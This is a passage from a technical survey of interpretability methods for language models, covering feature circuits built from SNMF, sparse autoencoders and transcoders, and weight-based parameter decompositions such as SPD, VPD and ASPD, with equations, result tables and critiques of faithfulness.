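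That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The second factorisation rebuilds narrow features out of broad ones, so a broad feature tends to resemble a blend of its narrower features. A blend of several directions should promote some of the same tokens as the individual directions, even if the model has no hierarchy. Comparing the broad features with blends of randomly chosen narrow ones would be a better test than comparing them with unrelated features.

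### From features to circuits

Scale is an obvious obstacle to using these features in circuits. Four hundred features are fewer than the 768 parts that SVD finds in a GPT-2 small MLP matrix, and far fewer than the tens of thousands of features in public SAEs. Features fitted to 200 sentences about 20 concepts may not include the ones needed for another task. Shafran and colleagues leave larger factorisations to future work and note that their update rule may limit scaling. In a survey, Barez and colleagues, including Shafran and Geva, describe SNMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations but say that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited.

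When the same group scaled up, it switched to a mixture model. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) trained one with up to 32,000 components on 100 million residual stream activations. The model describes each activation as a region's centre plus an offset within that region. On three geographical variables from the MIB benchmark, swapping selected components in Llama gave the expected answer 71% of the time on average, compared with 62% for SAE features. This method combines factorising with selecting, but it locates a variable within one layer and does not trace a circuit.

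*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses SNMF features to erase concepts from a model's weights. On four-option questions about the erased concept, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy after erasure was about 44% in both Gemma and Llama. CRISP, a method based on SAE features, reduced accuracy to 33% in Gemma and 37% in Llama, with similar damage to related knowledge. CRISP also fine-tunes the model, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of the features. When the SNMF method also edited the token embeddings, accuracy fell to 38% in Gemma and 29% in Llama.

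No published work appears to have built a task circuit from SNMF features. Scoring the features would be straightforward, because removing feature i at token t changes the layer's output by −Yᵢₜfᵢ, and attribution patching can estimate the effect of that change. However, ZY only approximates the activations, and neither the detection test nor the steering test measures whether the part it misses matters to a task. Connecting features across layers is harder than scoring them, because SNMF describes activations after the nonlinearity and does not identify which input directions activate a feature.

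Such a circuit would also have to improve on circuits of raw neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits of single MLP neurons perform as well as SAE circuits of equal sparsity. A circuit of 20 SNMF features in Llama could involve as many as 2,860 neurons, so a fair comparison would need to count neurons as well as features.

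## Circuits built from sparse autoencoder and transcoder features

Most researchers who build circuits from learned features use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or a variant of them. Like SNMF, an SAE represents activations as sums of features with non-negative coefficients, but it computes those coefficients with a learned encoder.

### A factorisation with a learned encoder

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation vector x as

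x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a feature direction of length 1, fᵢ is that feature's activation, b is a constant vector, and ε is the error, the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. For many tokens, this becomes the factorisation X ≈ FV, plus the constant, where F has one row per token and V has one row per feature.

An encoder computes the activations as f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W and c are learned. A decoder multiplies each activation by its direction and adds b, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

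‖x − x̂‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

so the SAE has to reconstruct x with little total activation. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

The penalty can also favour the wrong features. In the two-neuron example, input 3 was (1, 2), the sum of A = (1, 1) and B = (0, 1). With A and B scaled to length 1, reconstructing input 3 takes activations of 1.41 and 1, a total of 2.41. A single feature pointing along (1, 2) would need an activation of only 2.24. If the dictionary has room, the penalty therefore favours a separate feature for the combination, even though A and B can already reconstruct it. Real text contains too many combinations for each to get its own feature, but common ones may.

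Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and on every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions. The SAEs explained between 83% and 99% of the variance, with 3 to 215 features active per token on average. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used public SAEs.

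### Features and errors as nodes

To build a circuit, Marks and colleagues insert the decomposition into the model's computation. The error term ε supplies whatever the SAE misses, so the model's output does not change, but every feature activation now has a gradient. The program computes ε as x − x̂, so changing a feature's activation would change x̂ and ε by opposite amounts, and the gradient would always be zero. The researchers avoid this by holding ε constant when they compute the features' gradients.

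Each node is a feature or an error term at one token position. The researchers estimate its effect with attribution patching or, more accurately, by averaging gradients at ten points between the node's values on the two prompts. Varying the activations directly takes more computation than varying the token embeddings, as EAP-IG does, because nodes at different depths need separate passes. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

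They keep the nodes whose average effect, in absolute value, exceeds a threshold. They then score the edge from node u to a later node d as

∂L/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u(x′) − u(x))

The derivative ∂d/∂u holds every node between u and d constant, so it leaves out indirect effects. Another threshold removes weak edges. If there is no changed prompt x′, the method uses zero in place of u(x′). It relies entirely on the SAE for factorising and on the thresholds for selecting.

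### Small circuits and their error nodes

The main test was subject–verb agreement, for example choosing "do" over "does" after "The athletes that the manager likes". The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. On held-out prompts, about 100 feature nodes recovered most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 recovered most of Gemma's. Circuits of neurons needed around 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to recover half. Removing a few feature nodes from the full model eliminated its performance on the task, whereas the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

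These figures make the features look better than they are. An error node is a whole vector but counts as one node, and removing the residual stream's error nodes sharply lowered the performance the circuits could reach. The tests also skipped the first third of each circuit, because early nodes respond to specific words and the held-out prompts used different words.

The neuron baseline was also weak, because Marks and colleagues counted single coordinates of the residual stream and attention outputs as neurons, and the residual stream's axes are largely arbitrary. This may help explain why *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which used MLP neurons, found no such gap.

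The circuits that the researchers labelled by hand were much less faithful. For agreement across a relative clause, they chose thresholds that left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21, which means it accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance. Both circuits have features that detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs. Other features detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and help carry the number to the clause's last word. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a singular or plural noun phrase. This partial algorithm is plausible and easy to follow. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later tested relevance patching on the same task.

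### Human ratings of features and neurons

In the 2024 version of their study, Marks, Rager and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of individual units from 0 to 100. Raters saw the text that activated each unit most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the unit was ablated. The table gives the average ratings for randomly chosen units and for the 30 units with the largest estimated effects on each of two tasks. The profession task uses the classifier described below.

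| Units | Random | Agreement task | Profession task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| SAE features | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |

Factorising and selecting have separate effects here. Replacing random neurons with random features raised the average by 20 points. Selecting by task added another 10 to 29 points for features but made almost no difference for neurons, because selection can pick out clear units only if the dictionary contains them.

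The ratings cover the top 30 units, not whole circuits. Raters also tended to describe a feature's topic and overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns, which may have lowered the scores on the agreement task.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to correct a classifier, with a method they call SHIFT. They trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so nobody could tell from the labels whether the classifier had learned profession or gender.

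The researchers found the classifier's feature circuit, read the description of each feature, and ablated those they judged irrelevant to profession. In Pythia, they removed 55 of 67 features, many of which responded to gendered pronouns or names. In Gemma, they removed 43 of 46. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set, overall and for the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession.

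| Method | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Removing neurons | 75.5% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 5.6% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

The researchers could not interpret the neurons well enough to choose among them by hand, so they used the balanced data to find the neurons most responsible for predicting gender. Even with this advantage, removing those neurons worked less well. Removing randomly chosen SAE features had almost no effect.

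The task may be too easy to show that SAEs are necessary. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that ablating ten features of the embeddings, before the model has processed the text, gave 85.6% accuracy overall in Pythia and 72.3% for the worst group. Deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies and training a new classifier on an early layer gave 93.7% and 89.2%, as good as SHIFT with retraining. It attributes these results to the dataset rather than the method. A harder test would use an unwanted signal that could not be removed by deleting a list of words. The SHIFT experiment does show that people could tell from the features' descriptions which ones to ablate.

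Feature circuits can also show that what looks like one behaviour has several mechanisms. Marks and colleagues grouped tokens that Pythia predicted in similar ways and automatically computed circuits for thousands of these groups. The circuit for one group, which involved continuing numbered sequences, contained narrow features that recognise a pattern such as "Chapter 3 … Chapter" and recall the 3, and general features for the next item in a sequence, which together give 4. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko (2025) adapted the method to a model with 30 times as many parameters and found features that detect a task in the prompt's examples and others that carry it out.

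### From autoencoders to transcoders

SAE features are hard to trace through an MLP. Suppose two features before the MLP have activations p and q, and a neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1). If q is 0, raising p from 0 to 1 doesn't change the neuron's output. If q is 1, the same change raises the output by 1. The first feature's effect on anything downstream of the neuron therefore depends on the input, and with thousands of neurons in between, no single weight describes that effect.

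A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP instead of describing its activations. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output through a layer of sparse features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it writes to the residual stream. The strength of the direct connection between two features in different layers is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector, which is the same for every input. However, training a transcoder to match the MLP's outputs doesn't ensure that it computes them the same way.

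Several layers often seem to strengthen the same feature in turn, and separate transcoders represent it again at each layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to merge these copies. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

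ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

where aₖ holds the activations of layer k's features and Dₖ→ℓ holds the decoder vectors they use for layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty.

In a graph for a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Merging features across layers takes more compute in training, because each feature needs a decoder vector for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with two million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on an H100 GPU.

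### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's prediction gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement model built from the largest CLT predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with over 80% confidence.

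Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact version for a single prompt, called the local replacement model. They add back each prediction error and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and the only nonlinearities left are the features' activation thresholds.

An attribution graph shows this computation. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the likely next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

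A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w adds up every linear route from its decoder vectors to t's encoder vector, including routes through the fixed attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold.

The full graph can have millions of edges, so selection follows. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. A node's influence on the output is the sum over all paths, with the shares multiplied along each path. If the output gets 75% of its input from a feature, and that feature gets 40% of its own from a certain token, the token has an influence of 0.3 through that path. With the matrix M of these shares, the total over all paths is

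M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) introduced *circuit-tracer*, a library for finding feature circuits, because the existing tools were scattered across several libraries.

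The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, has parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, while another works out its last digit with a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give.

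The graphs hold the attention weights fixed, so they do not show why a head attends where it does. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the heads attend there because it follows "Aunt". Franco and Crovella's singular-vector traces do address why heads attend where they do, but leave out the MLPs.

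The features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They therefore group related features by hand, which takes judgement and makes it harder to compare graphs across prompts.

### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

A local replacement model can match the original model's output while computing it differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same small changes in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers.

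Critics argue that the CLT's sparsity penalty makes one kind of mismatch likely. The penalty for an active feature is proportional to

tanh(c · ‖w‖ · a)

where a is its activation, c is a constant, and ‖w‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. Take a = 1, c = 1 and decoder vectors of length 1. Two features that each write to one layer cost 2 · tanh(1), or 1.52. One feature that writes to both layers costs tanh(√2), or 0.89. If an early feature can predict a later layer's output, extending it is cheaper than activating a new feature there, even when the model really computes that output from an intermediate result.

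The critics demonstrated this on a small network with weights they set by hand. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1). If both pairs differ, two of the four intermediate values are 1 and the output is 1. Otherwise the output is 0.

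A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on all 16 inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly, so the CLT's circuit skips the intermediate step. The real network depends on the intermediate values, and cutting the connection between its layers breaks it. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps. Reconstruction error cannot reveal this problem, because the CLT's error was zero.

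The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the critics' CLT often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, almost all the contributions to the predicted token in CLT graphs came from the first two layers.

They also compared graphs from per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering against these features changed the prediction to "selling". Steering had a similar effect on an invented licence, so the features are not specific to the memorised text. The CLT graph had no equivalent features and suggested pure memorisation. However, the true circuit is unknown, so the CLT graph could be right and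 the per-layer transcoders could be adding steps that the model doesn't use.

One commenter wanted the toy example to show the CLT failing on inputs other than 1 and −1, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters mainly when it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The critics agreed that this test would be useful, but replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently, as two methods of multiplication do. Another commenter pointed out that a single layer could compute the toy function and asked whether it matters that the CLT misses the second step. It matters if the aim is to learn how this network computes the answer, which is the purpose of a circuit.

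In the most informative reply, a commenter described trying the proposed remedy on Qwen 3. The remedy adds up the decoder lengths layer by layer, so that the penalty grows in proportion to the number of layers a feature writes to. The commenter saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. This informal result suggests that the length calculation is not the whole explanation. The toy example remains valid, and Ameisen and colleagues had noted a similar risk. In their capital-city example, per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, which the CLT graph could not show.

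### Learning feature circuits by regression

In June 2026, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, proposed finding the connections between SAE features without patching or gradients. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the features' activations on many prompts and predicts each later layer's features from an earlier layer's. It minimises

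‖Zⱼ − AᵀZᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖₁

where Zᵢ and Zⱼ hold the activations at the earlier and later layers, with one column per observation. The penalty on the sum of absolute weights sets most entries of A to zero, and the remaining entries are the edges. The model's order of computation gives their direction.

Yin and colleagues compared the method with EAP and EAP-IG on 17 transformers with known circuits, using the models' own components as units. They counted the edges that each method wrongly added or left out.

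| Method | Average edge errors | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s |

The method was therefore about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast. But this benchmark does not test circuits of SAE features, for which no known answers exist.

Regression finds features that vary together, whether or not one affects the other. In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues traced a feature for words ending in "-self" back through five layers, which looks like a concept persisting through the model. They also found an edge from a feature for hunger and thirst to the "-self" feature, which they attribute to sentences where the two occur together. Patching the hunger feature could test whether it affects the "-self" feature.

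The researchers also repeated the profession experiment. In Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to find the features to inspect, compared with 908 for SHIFT, and the retrained classifiers reached 96.9% and 96.0% accuracy. This supports the claim about speed, but deleting gendered words nearly solves this task. CircuitLasso ranked features at only one layer here, so the experiment did not test its edges between layers.

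## Learned decomposition of a model's weights

SVD cannot split a matrix into more parts than the matrix's rank, and it doesn't take into account how later layers use those parts. Transcoders can have any number of features, but they replace the model's own layers with a different network. Learned parameter decomposition aims to avoid these problems by finding components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input.

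This approach factorises the weights into components and, at the same time, trains a function to select the components that each input requires. Selection also provides the constraint that the factorisation needs, because the components are trained so that the model can do without most of them on most inputs.

### From whole components to rank-one pieces

Braun and colleagues introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each APD component is a complete set of weights for the network, so 100 components take 100 times the network's memory. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate each component's importance, keeps the k most important, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) object to APD's memory use and to its gradient-based estimates, which can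 misjudge importance. They add that APD works only for a narrow range of settings, including k, and that nobody knows the right k for a real model in advance.

Their own method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

As in SVD, each subcomponent reads along v and writes along u. But the directions need not be at right angles, and C can exceed the matrix's rank. For each subcomponent, a small network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1, meaning how far the model depends on that subcomponent for the current input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

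m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so the subcomponent has to be harmless whether it is on, off or partly on.

The loss has four terms. The first is the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The next two compare the masked model's output with the original's, one with every layer masked and the other with one layer masked at a time. The last sums gᵖ over all subcomponents, for some positive p. Without it, training could set every importance to 1 and ablate nothing.

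Partial ablation rules out decompositions that merely memorise. Suppose a weight multiplies its input by 1, and a decomposition splits it into A = 1, used for sentences about dogs, B = 1, used for sentences about cats, and C = −1, which is never important. The parts add up to 1, and A alone gives the right output for sentences about dogs. But B and C both count as unimportant for those sentences, so a mask may keep B on and turn C off, which doubles the output. Training therefore penalises this split and favours a single component.

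Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they mostly knew. One was Elhage and colleagues' pentagon network, which has five features, though SVD splits it into only two parts. SPD was given 20 subcomponents and used five, one for each feature. Their directions were correct and their lengths were within 1% of the correct values, whereas APD's components were about 10% too short. When the researchers inserted a two-dimensional identity matrix into the network, SPD split the matrix into two subcomponents and left the rest unused. APD failed on this modified network.

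A harder test used a network that computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, but its 50 subcomponents of the output matrix acted as a single block. APD had split the output matrix into about 100 pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD is right and that k was badly chosen for APD. But they did not know beforehand which answer to expect, so this network is weak evidence that SPD is more accurate.

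### Searching for the most harmful masks

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that random masks were not enough for language models. Suppose 100 unimportant subcomponents each change an output by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards. Under random masks the changes mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.3. A mask that keeps every upward change and removes every downward one gives an error of 5. The paper's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses gradient ascent to search for such masks during training and penalises the error they cause.

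The search can also be too strong. In a model with superposition, inactive features cause small interference of this kind, and a search that could tune its masks to each input would make all of that interference add up. When the researchers evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the search use the same masks for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults.

VPD's other new term discourages subcomponents that combine unrelated functions. This penalty grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important. With importances of 0 or 1, the penalty for one subcomponent important on eight tokens is 8 · log₂(1 + 8), or 25.4. For two subcomponents important on four tokens each, the total is 2 · 4 · log₂(1 + 4), or 18.6. The plain importance penalty is 8 in both cases, so it doesn't favour splitting the subcomponent.

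| Loss term | What it penalises | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the model under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the model under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Sum of gᵖ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Frequency | Sum of gᵖ · log₂(1 + the subcomponent's total gᵖ in the batch) | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Weight error | Squared difference between W and the sum of subcomponents | 10⁷ |

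VPD treats the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents as one more component, so the parts add up exactly to the original weights. Because this component has an importance of zero, training pushes any useful computation out of it.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a general text collection. They left out the embeddings and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 were important at each token, which is 2.1% of those in use, or about 8.5 per matrix.

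Keeping only those subcomponents makes the model much less accurate. The table lists the model's prediction loss and the fraction of its original training it had needed to reach the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
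| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The model also withstands only a limited search for harmful masks. Its KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. A uniform guess over the model's vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because of the interference problem, but they expect much more is achievable. They have no firm rule for how much is enough.

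Many subcomponents have a clear role. To measure this, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked the model to pick the one that didn't belong. VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, as long as importances below 0.1 were ignored. Some subcomponents are still polysemantic. For example, one in the first MLP responds to women's names and to various scientific contexts.

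The attention subcomponents are the most distinctive result because they are not tied to single heads. A query subcomponent reads one direction from the residual stream and writes to the queries of every head in its layer. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important on over 96% of tokens, together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention in every head that had it. A circuit with heads as units would list several previous-token heads without showing that they share one mechanism.

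Another query subcomponent in that layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matters mainly when an earlier "it" or "there" activates a matching key subcomponent, as in "there is". This pairing is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs with VPD subcomponents, per-layer transcoders or cross-layer transcoders, and measured how much the prediction loss rose. VPD gave the smallest increase for a given number of active units or active parameters. But VPD was trained on the model's final output, whereas the transcoders were trained on each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had the best results in every test.

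The performance of those transcoders depends on whether their input is the original model's residual stream or one that already contains the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

| Method | Tested on original inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
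| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders evidently learned to compensate for one pattern of errors instead of learning what each MLP does. An explanation of an MLP should hold whatever the other layers do, so this stability is better evidence for VPD than the first comparison. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less fragile, with increases of 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place.

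VPD also does not keep splitting features as the dictionary grows. When given between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, it consistently used between 6,500 and 7,000 by this test's count, whereas transcoders used nearly all their features. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times larger, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

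The number of subcomponents is stable, but the subcomponents themselves vary between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts and looked for each subcomponent's closest match in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions read, 0.48 for those written, and only 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 (per-layer) and 0.61 (cross-layer), and SVD returns the same parts every time. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a subcomponent from one run should not count as *the* mechanism for a behaviour until it also appears in other runs.

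### A circuit of six and a circuit of 150

To find a circuit, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the subcomponents fixed and learn new importances for a single prompt, requiring only that the model still predict one chosen token. This step is pure selection. They then score the edge from subcomponent s to subcomponent t as

∂aₜ/∂aₛ · aₛ · gₛ

where a is the amount a subcomponent reads from its input, and the gradient leaves out paths through other subcomponents.

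After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Selection without harmful masks left six subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895. They form two paths. One carries information about the princess's gender to the token "lost" through the last attention layer, and the other detects the verb and promotes a pronoun. The six subcomponents also work on "The lady lost".

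But when the researchers kept these six subcomponents whole and searched for harmful masks on everything else, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Using such masks to select the circuit from the start gave 150 subcomponents, and the probability in the same test was 0.443. The corresponding circuit for "The prince lost" had 160 subcomponents and shared 95 with the first. In a second case, closing an angle bracket, the circuit had 14 subcomponents when selected without harmful masks and 158 when selected with them.

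Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six-part circuit is unfaithful to the model's computation, and that most published methods for finding circuits with masks probably share the fault. Their test sets a higher standard than those methods are claimed to meet. The harmful masks can leave a rival pathway on while removing whatever normally suppresses it, so the circuit has to work under conditions that never occur in the intact model. The six subcomponents are sufficient in the ordinary sense, but the test refutes the further claim that the rest of the model does not matter to this prediction. The circuit's score also suggests that the rest matters, because it is well above the model's.

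The larger circuit is a better account, but nobody has explained it, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not try to interpret the whole graph. The six subcomponents correspond almost exactly to the strongest paths among the 150. The graph's edges record only how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on one prompt, so the graph cannot compute the model's output by itself.

Ablations support parts of this explanation. In the bracket example, removing the third layer's attention output at the last token shifted probability from the correct type of closing bracket to a wrong one. The probability of a closing angle bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.02, while that of a closing round bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279.

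The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. Fine-tuning with 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects than the edit, while fine-tuning with ten examples disturbed unrelated text more. They chose this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons, so the edit shows what is possible in a favourable case.

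### Tying weight components to activation features

VPD learns mostly from the model's final output, which may be a weak guide to one matrix deep inside a large model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, therefore train each matrix's components on that matrix's own output. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), appeared in September 2026. It approximates the output as

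ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

where g_c is 1 if feature c of a sparse autoencoder is active and 0 otherwise. The method trains the autoencoder and the components together to minimise

‖y − ŷ‖² + ‖r − r̂‖²

where y is the matrix's true output, r is the residual stream vector and r̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Each weight component thus comes with an activation feature that determines when it acts.

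This gives up part of the original aim, because the components need not add up to the weights and training does not test whether the model can work without the inactive ones. ASPD is in some ways closer to a transcoder. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formula in which each component reads the same direction that activates it.

They compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. The table gives scores on the intruder test, where random guessing scores 0.20. The last column ignores importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend.

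| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | VPD, above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

ASPD components therefore remain readable in a model with eight billion parameters, at least for one matrix. It is less certain that VPD fails on the larger models. Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves and used the same importance coefficient for all three models, although VPD's developers say it usually needs tuning for each model. The three matrices also do different jobs, so the rows differ in more than model size. Adding the local output loss to VPD, with the same filter, raised its scores to 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen, which suggests the training signal accounts for some of the gap.

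In an editing test, Cao and colleagues deleted the components that most affected a chosen feature of a separate autoencoder. On Qwen, 5.3% of the resulting change in feature activations was in the chosen feature, compared with 5.0% for the transcoder and 2.0% for VPD. This is fairly precise for one feature among tens of thousands, but nearly all of the change was still in other features. None of the tests measures how well the model predicts text when the components replace the matrix.

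Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and used them to study the IOI circuit. In induction head 5.5, a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names produced most of the attention from the second "John" to "went", and deleting both components removed that attention. In S-inhibition head 8.6, deleting a query component for prepositions and a key component that responds to names, especially repeated ones, sharply reduced the head's attention to the second "John".

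This adds detail to a known circuit, since the researchers began with the heads and token positions that Wang and colleagues had identified. Their edits test single attention patterns, not whether the components together can complete the task. Some components are also too broad. The strongest one for copying "Mary" in name mover 9.6 responds to women in general and promotes female names over male ones. It distinguishes Mary from John but would not distinguish Mary from Anna, and many IOI prompts contain two names of the same gender.

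### Cost, settings and whole mechanisms

VPD takes a lot of compute for the size of the model it explains. The network that predicts the importances is an eight-layer transformer whose published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model itself. Training it used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as training the model, with several extra passes at each step to search for harmful masks. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger importance networks, and suggest saving compute by decomposing a model only for a narrow set of texts.

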